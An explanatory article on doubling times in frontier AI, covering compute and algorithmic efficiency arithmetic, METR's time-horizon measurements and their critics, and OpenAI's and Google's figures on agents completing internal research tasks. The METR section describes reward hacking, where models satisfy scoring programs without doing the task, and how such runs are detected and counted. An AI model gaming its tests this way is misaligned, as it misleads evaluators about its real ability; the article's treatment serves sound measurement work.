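# Doubling times of frontier AI capability, and how new chips and AI-assisted research change them

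## What a doubling time measures and what can shorten it

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. It suits exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Researchers who follow artificial intelligence report doubling times for the length of task a model can complete, the computing power used to train a model, and the world's supply of AI chips. Each figure measures how fast one quantity grows, although people often quote these figures as the speed of AI progress as a whole.

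Two formulas convert between a doubling time of T months and a yearly growth factor:

factor a year = 2^(12/T)

T = 12 / log2(factor a year)

Here log2 of a factor is the number of doublings it contains, so log2 of 8 is 3, because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. Discussions of METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, often cite doubling times of seven months, about four months and 89 days. Doubling every seven months gives growth of 3.3 times a year, every four months 8 times, and every 89 days (4.1 doublings in 365 days) about 17 times. A small difference between short doubling times has a large effect on growth. Over two years, doubling every four months gives growth of 64 times, and doubling every 89 days gives nearly 300 times.

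### Where the growth comes from

Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given moment. A developer first pretrains such a model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Running a model, for a customer or a researcher, is called inference, and RL also needs a lot of it because the model has to run to produce each attempt. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as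 a fixed cost, since a developer can copy the finished model freely, and inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

All of this takes computing power, so growth depends mainly on better chips, more spending on chips, and better methods (a term that usually includes better data). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough yearly factor for each. The doublings and doubling times below are calculated with the formulas.

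| Input | Factor a year | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips (work per dollar) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 20.5 months |
| More spending on chips | 2.5 | 1.3 | 9.1 months |
| Better methods | 3 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| All three together | 11.25 | 3.5 | 3.4 months |

The factors multiply, so the total number of doublings in a year is the sum of the doublings from each factor. Chips that do 1.5 times the work per dollar, bought with 2.5 times the dollars, give 3.75 times the computation. If new methods also need only a third of the computation for the same result, the developer has the equivalent of 11.25 times the computation it had a year earlier. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds, so the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

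Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (OpenAI, 2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, with better methods contributing a factor of 25. That is about 23 doublings in six years, or roughly one every three months.

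The rest of the arithmetic here uses one illustrative example, in which training compute grows 5x a year (T about 5.2 months) and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year (T about 7.6 months). Effective compute then grows 15x a year and doubles about every 3.1 months. Adding the rates gives the same answer: 1/T = 1/5.2 + 1/7.6. Because the rates add, the combined doubling time is always shorter than the shortest of its parts.

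The example's 5x a year for compute matches the current estimate for frontier language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of measured growth rates. The 3x a year for better methods is much less certain. One estimate listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3x, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate from models' benchmark scores and training compute, and gets about 9x for the models with the best methods at each date, with a range of 3x to 40x. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x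 to 50x. If the ends of that last interval replace the 3x in the example, effective compute doubles every 3.6 months or every 1.5 months, so a doubling time for effective compute depends largely on the assumed rate of improvement in methods.

The factors may also not be independent, because some methods save more the larger the training run. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer (the network design of nearly all current language models) beat the older LSTM design by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. When the results are extrapolated to frontier scale, the switch to the transformer and a rebalancing of model size against data account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Developers could get most of that gain by scaling up, without discovering anything new. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence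 Explosion* concludes that only a factor of about 2.6 of the 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is independent of scale, or 0.09 a year in natural logarithms. That part alone would double in nearly eight years.

If this is right, a halt in the growth of training compute would also remove much of the methods factor, and multiplying the inputs is more a way to account for growth than to forecast what happens when one input changes. However, Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates from experiments at 10^18 FLOP or below to a conclusion about 10^23 FLOP. The experiments also leave out gains from better data, which may account for most of the recent progress.

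### A single gain and a faster rate

Suppose a laboratory finds an improvement that multiplies its effective compute by k, once. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

T × log2(k)

and growth carries on at the old rate. On a logarithmic chart the line moves up and keeps its slope. In the illustrative example, a twofold gain is worth 3.1 months and a tenfold gain about 10 months. That can matter a great deal in a race between companies, but the doubling time is still 3.1 months.

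Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such improvements "compute multipliers". He says every frontier company regularly finds many of them, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally one of about 10x. Six improvements of 1.2x multiply to about 3x, so a company that finds one every two months is only keeping up the 3x a year in the example. Amodei made a similar argument about DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low training cost drew wide attention. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he places the model on a cost curve that was already falling and calls it "on-trend at best", even if one accepts the stated cost.

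The doubling time shortens only if improvements become larger or more frequent and stay that way. If the company finds a 1.2x improvement every month instead of every two months, its methods improve about 9x a year, its effective compute grows 45x a year, and its doubling time falls from 3.1 to 2.2 months. The doubling time for methods alone halves, but the combined doubling time falls by less than a third because training compute still grows at its old pace.

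A large single gain can give the same number, which makes early data hard to interpret. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its starting value.

| Case (illustrative) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trend, 15x a year | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |
| Usual trend plus one threefold gain in the first year | 45 | 675 | 10,125 |
| Methods improve 9x a year instead of 3x | 45 | 2,025 | 91,125 |

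After one year, the single threefold gain and the faster rate are indistinguishable, and they diverge only in the second year. The single gain saves just under five months on every milestone, however distant, while the faster rate saves more time on more distant milestones, from three and a half months on one that lay a year away to more than ten months on one that lay three years away.

A jump in capability and a steeper trend can also happen together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the best fit on three of four capability measures shows both for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Their trend is two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

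People most easily mistake a continuing trend for a faster one when new chips come out. If each generation of a chip line is 2.8 times better than the last, and a new generation arrives every 12 months, the line contributes a steady doubling every 8.1 months. If earlier generations brought the same improvement at the same interval, the measured trend already includes the next one, and its launch doesn't shorten the doubling time. If the interval grew to 18 months, the contribution would slow to a doubling every 12.1 months, even though each launch would look just as impressive.

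Hardware improves unevenly, so a trend measured over a short period can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Measuring only the later period would suggest a dramatic acceleration. New chips also take time to have an effect because they improve only what a company buys from then on, whereas a better method, according to *GATE*, raises the value of every chip already in place.

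A doubling time can also lengthen if one input stops growing. Epoch AI splits the past growth of training compute into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips per training run (1.69x) and longer runs (1.53x). Runs cannot keep getting longer forever. If they stopped, and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year instead of 3.6x, and its doubling time would rise from 6.4 to 9.6 months. Epoch AI considers such a slowdown possible after 2027, unless developers compensate with even more chips. The other inputs would then have to grow faster just to maintain the old doubling time.

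Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds for automated AI research at "double the rate of progress", which a footnote defines as two years of baseline progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x, and doubling that rate means growing about 81x in a year. Doubling the yearly gain instead would give only 18x. If compute kept growing at 3x, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27x in the year, which is three years of progress at its usual rate. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because the earlier version could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity. That is a much weaker condition, since doubling the research input does not necessarily double progress.

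### Measures that have a slope but no doubling time

Some of the most useful measures of AI do not double in any meaningful sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, a choice it describes as arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from every score would change nothing about the models, but it would turn the 15% rise between these two into a 67% rise. A "doubling" from 150 to 300 would therefore mean nothing. The difference between two scores stays the same after such a shift, so progress on the index is measured in points a year. The number of points also depends on the scale, so a slope of 14 points a year is informative only when compared with another slope on the same index. If the slope doubles, progress on the index has become twice as fast.

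Pretraining losses are similar. The usual measure, log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting the next token in data it has not seen, so lower is better. It is already a logarithm, so the equivalent of a constant growth factor is a fall of a fixed amount each year or with each tenfold increase in compute. It also cannot fall forever, because part of any text is unpredictable. A halving time could be calculated, but halving the loss from 4 to 2 is a different achievement from halving it from 2 to 1, which may be impossible.

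A time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, does have a natural zero and does double. To compare it with the ECI, Epoch AI takes its logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. When the ECI was released, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. This relationship was an observation from that time, and it may not hold for later models.

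The same caution applies when comparing quantities that all have proper doubling times. Epoch AI's dashboard gives doubling times of 5.2 months for the training compute of frontier language models, 9 months for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and 1.7 years for chip performance per dollar. These figures describe one industry over overlapping years, but they don't conflict because they measure different quantities. Even two measures of "capacity" can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

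Converting one doubling time into another requires knowing how the two quantities are related. If effective compute doubled every three months, the time horizon would double every six months if it rose with the square root of effective compute, and every three months if it rose in proportion. Nobody has established which relation holds for capability in general. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

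## METR's time horizon: from seven months to about four

The most widely quoted doubling time in AI comes from METR's measurements of the time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long-term trends. Models soon reach top scores on a test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. METR avoided this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them.

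### How METR arrives at a doubling time

METR draws its tasks from three collections. The first has 66 single steps in a software developer's work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer tasks. The third, RE-Bench, has problems on which most human experts make progress when given eight hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its current measurements. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check.

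METR then pays professionals in these fields, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the models. They earn extra for speed or success, and an attempt fails if the person gives up, submits a wrong answer or runs past eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took during a quality check of the task.

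To test a model, METR connects it to tools through a program called a scaffold and adjusts the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored by exploiting a flaw in the task, and change the score where necessary.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

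odds of success = (H / t)^b

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when t equals H the odds are even and the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has H = 2 hours and b = 1. Each doubling of task length then halves its odds.

| Task length (illustrative) | Odds of success | Chance of success |
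|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If later models have equally steep curves, their 80% horizons will also be a quarter of their 50% horizons, and both will double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels.

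Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that set a record when they came out, and fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, but exponential growth fitted much better.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split the problems. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

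### The trend depends on where it starts

METR's first time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025), found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in early 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later. That 1,500-fold increase is about ten and a half doublings in 72 months, or one every just under seven months.

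The paper was later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and the longest time horizon it reports is now about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3. Both versions say the trend may have accelerated around 2024. The original evidence for a doubling every three to five months was only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With the 2025 models added, the post's estimate is about 3.5 months.

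In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which measures the same quantity with a larger suite. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times in days under both suites, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them. The last two columns are calculated from the newer doubling times, and the final one extends each trend from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

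| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth a year | Implied horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6x | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9x | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17x | 124 hours |

All three trends come from the same data, but their projections for 13 months ahead differ almost sixfold. The line from 2019 includes several years of slower growth, so it is a poor guide to the present if the pace has changed. The line from 2024 describes recent progress more closely, but it uses only some of the 11 record-setting models in Time Horizon 1.1. The 131-day figure, or 4.3 months, is a reasonable compromise, and it is the source of the common claim that horizons double about every four months.

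The doubling time for the full series barely changed because METR did not measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 again, but kept their old values and joined the new estimates to them. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimate for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The 32 months between these two models therefore contain 6.5 doublings on the new values, up from 5.7 on the old ones.

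METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that the change slightly alters the quantity it estimates. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but attributes only a small part of the difference to that. But on identical tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Differences of this size between two models on the chart may therefore mean very little.

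On 3 March 2026, METR revised its estimates again to correct a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that favours flatter curves. When a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) put the reduction for recent models at up to 20%. Reducing the newest value by 20%, about a third of a doubling, would lengthen the average doubling time between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about eight days, from 151 to 159. (A line fitted through all the models, as in the table, gives a shorter doubling time than these two endpoints.) The correction therefore affects comparisons between recent models much more than the trend since 2023.

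Doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

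Nearly half of the doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall below 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult, which may explain some of the speed since 2023. However, frontier models left that range around the end of 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released that December, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, released the following August. That is a little over two doublings in eight months, so the horizon kept doubling about every four months in the range where Fithian's analysis gives each doubling full weight. Other measures also show faster progress since 2024, though Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

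### Where the suite runs out of hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous record holder, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in mid-January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. It reached half that within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

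She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. A model at the low end would have been no better than the previous record holder. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

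The interval is so wide because the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% success point to locate it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, was even closer to the limit of what the suite can measure. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by The Decoder.

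Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's horizon precisely. Suppose the estimate depended on these five alone, all exactly 16 hours long, and the model's curve was as steep as in the earlier example. Success on two of them would give odds of 2 to 3 and a horizon of about 11 hours. Success on three would give 24 hours, so one more success would more than double the estimate. METR uses the whole suite, which steadies the estimate, but shorter tasks that a model nearly always completes provide little information about where its limit lies.

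METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", and since May METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This limits what the chart can show about 2026. A result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with a model on the four-month trend, one well above it, or, given the interval, one no better than Claude Opus 4.6.

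The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Even the measured times are biased downward, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and three others give up, the task counts as four hours long, although it would take a typical professional longer.

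*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, tested how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

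If every human time is too short by the same factor, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope, just as a one-time gain moves it up. The doubling time changes only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, though he could not test this. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. Time estimates that are too high for the longest tasks would have the opposite effect.

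Reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, can also distort the longest time-horizon estimates. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs. Some of the tasks it revised or removed for Time Horizon 1.1 had been easy to exploit this way.

How METR counts these runs can change whether the measured horizon is above or below a given task length. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on eight-hour tasks, 30 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon below eight hours, while counting it as success gives 60% and a horizon above eight hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives 43%. None of these rates clearly measures the model's true ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. With so few long tasks,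 a handful of disputed runs could shift the result considerably.

### Gary Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, has attacked the chart since 2025. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected how METR used them. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using human working time to measure a task's difficulty. One of his examples is a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which METR's data lists at 23 hours and 37 minutes. A person may need that long because the specification runs to 3,000 words and has many special cases, but that does not mean an AI will find the task harder than every shorter one.

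METR's own data partly supports him. On the original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the time a task takes a person fully captured its difficulty, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance on each of them. Human completion time predicts a model's average performance over many tasks but is a poor predictor of its performance on any particular one.

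An average may be enough to estimate a doubling time. Tasks that take people longer are harder for models on the whole, and the horizon has risen fairly steadily for years. METR has also applied the method to benchmarks in other domains, where it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes a model's performance on one kind of software task, while a doubling time of several months seems to hold more widely.

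Marcus's other main complaint is that METR reports the task length at which a model fails half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded to alarm over the Mythos result by arguing that the model had exhausted the task suite only at this arbitrary level, and that there was still plenty of room at 80% success and even more at 95%. He is right that the choice of level matters a great deal to anyone relying on a model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses METR's chart to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

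Requiring higher reliability would delay the trend without changing its doubling time. On the curve in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is two doublings below the 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach any given task length at 80% reliability about nine months after they reached it at 50%. The delay would be about 18 months for 95% reliability and a little over two years for 99%.

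That calculation depends on the curve keeping its shape at high reliability, which nobody has measured. METR expects the trend there to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. A logistic curve also approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but a model's real success rate could level off at, say, 97% if it occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction. It would then have no 99% horizon. So Marcus is right that the chart doesn't measure reliable performance.

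He adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools around the model (its scaffold), such as code interpreters and programs that verify its work, rather than from scaling up the model itself. METR measures a model together with its scaffold, so the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters mainly for forecasts that assume more computing power will extend the line, and little for describing what AI systems can do.

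Other critics focus on how much the tasks differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about jobs. He cites differences that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

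METR accepts most of this. It says its human times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that someone who knows it would be faster. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Horizons on real work inside AI companies are much shorter. Naam puts them at 9 to 16 minutes for 80% success.

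METR's newest suite addresses some of these complaints, as well as the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for publicly available models in November, on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take a person far longer than those in the old suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found little of use in the results, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

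## Task lengths in OpenAI's and Google's own work

Companies can avoid artificial tasks by counting how often AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) succeed at jobs the companies' own researchers give them. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026, and Google did so in October. In November, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark charts greatly overstate both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving.

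### How the companies count success

The first figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and cover January to July. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to analyse tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person, then calculated each group's success rate. It counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth" outcome, left out uncertain cases, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

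So the human times are estimates, and the sample includes only tasks that researchers chose to hand over and whose results left a record. A crashed training run leaves a clear record, but a poor choice between two research ideas may not. The sample probably leans towards work that is easy to check, which would make the agents look better than they are.

The September figures also count tasks as successes when a person helped, and in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had intervened at least once. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows human help and sets no minimum success rate, so a system can meet it and still often fail at much shorter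 tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam says OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so the September and November series shouldn't be combined.

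Success depends heavily on the kind of work, with agents doing best at monitoring and explaining and worst at building software and environments. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching runs, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows the same pattern across broader categories for August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

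Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it shows a level and not a growth rate. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although Google is automating some components with humans still involved. Before the release, people with direct access to the project told Bloomberg that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work (*Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*). Google denied that it was underperforming in coding, and another employee denied that it struggled with messy tasks.

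### Two growth rates from the same results

The rough time horizons below come from fitting the logistic curve that METR uses for its own data to OpenAI's success rates in March and October. The fits assume that tasks take 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges. In March, doubling the task length halved the odds of success, from 0.30 to 0.15. In October, it reduced them by just over a third, from 0.85 to 0.54.

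| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6x | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x | 18 months |

The two doubling times differ so much because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks.

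The 80% horizons are also far less reliable, because they are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more down to a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. At 37%, the horizon would be under ten minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases. The March value of the 50% horizon is less certain, and changing March's success rate on the longer tasks by two percentage points either way gives doubling times from 3.6 to 6.9 months. The data therefore support a rough doubling time of five months at 50%, provided the tasks stayed comparable, but do not support any doubling time at 80%.

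METR's chart has no precise benchmark figure for the same months because its suite ran out of hard tasks in the spring. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows an indirect comparison, since about five points on it corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. That converts to a doubling every 3.7 months, or 3.8x growth from March to October, compared with 2.6x for the 50% horizon on real work. On this rough comparison, performance on real work improved quickly, but more slowly than performance on benchmarks.

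### How large the gap in level is

Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, so it matches the unadjusted calculation above only by coincidence. Horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of AI rapidly taking over AI research, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

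Part of this gap comes from extending the benchmark trend past METR's measurements. The last 80% horizon on the chart is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, which is less than half of Naam's ratio.

METR had answered much of the objection about level before Naam wrote, by warning that its human times are those of people new to a project. Naam acknowledges an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, its 16-minute tasks could correspond to tasks of 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The predicted nine hours would then be about 3.3 times as long, a gap of less than two doublings. But ten times is the top of the estimate, and OpenAI does not say, in describing its method, how well the imagined person knows the project.

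Naam also grants that *AI 2027* based its scenario on METR's task lengths and said that real work might differ significantly. The forecasters have since revised their forecasts, so a comparison with the original scenario does not test their current views. His criticism applies more strongly to people who treat benchmark hours as hours of real work. He cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 14 to 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's October results.

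Unclear goals could explain why the gap is wider at 80% than at 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that workplace goals may change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as stated, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he says that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions much.

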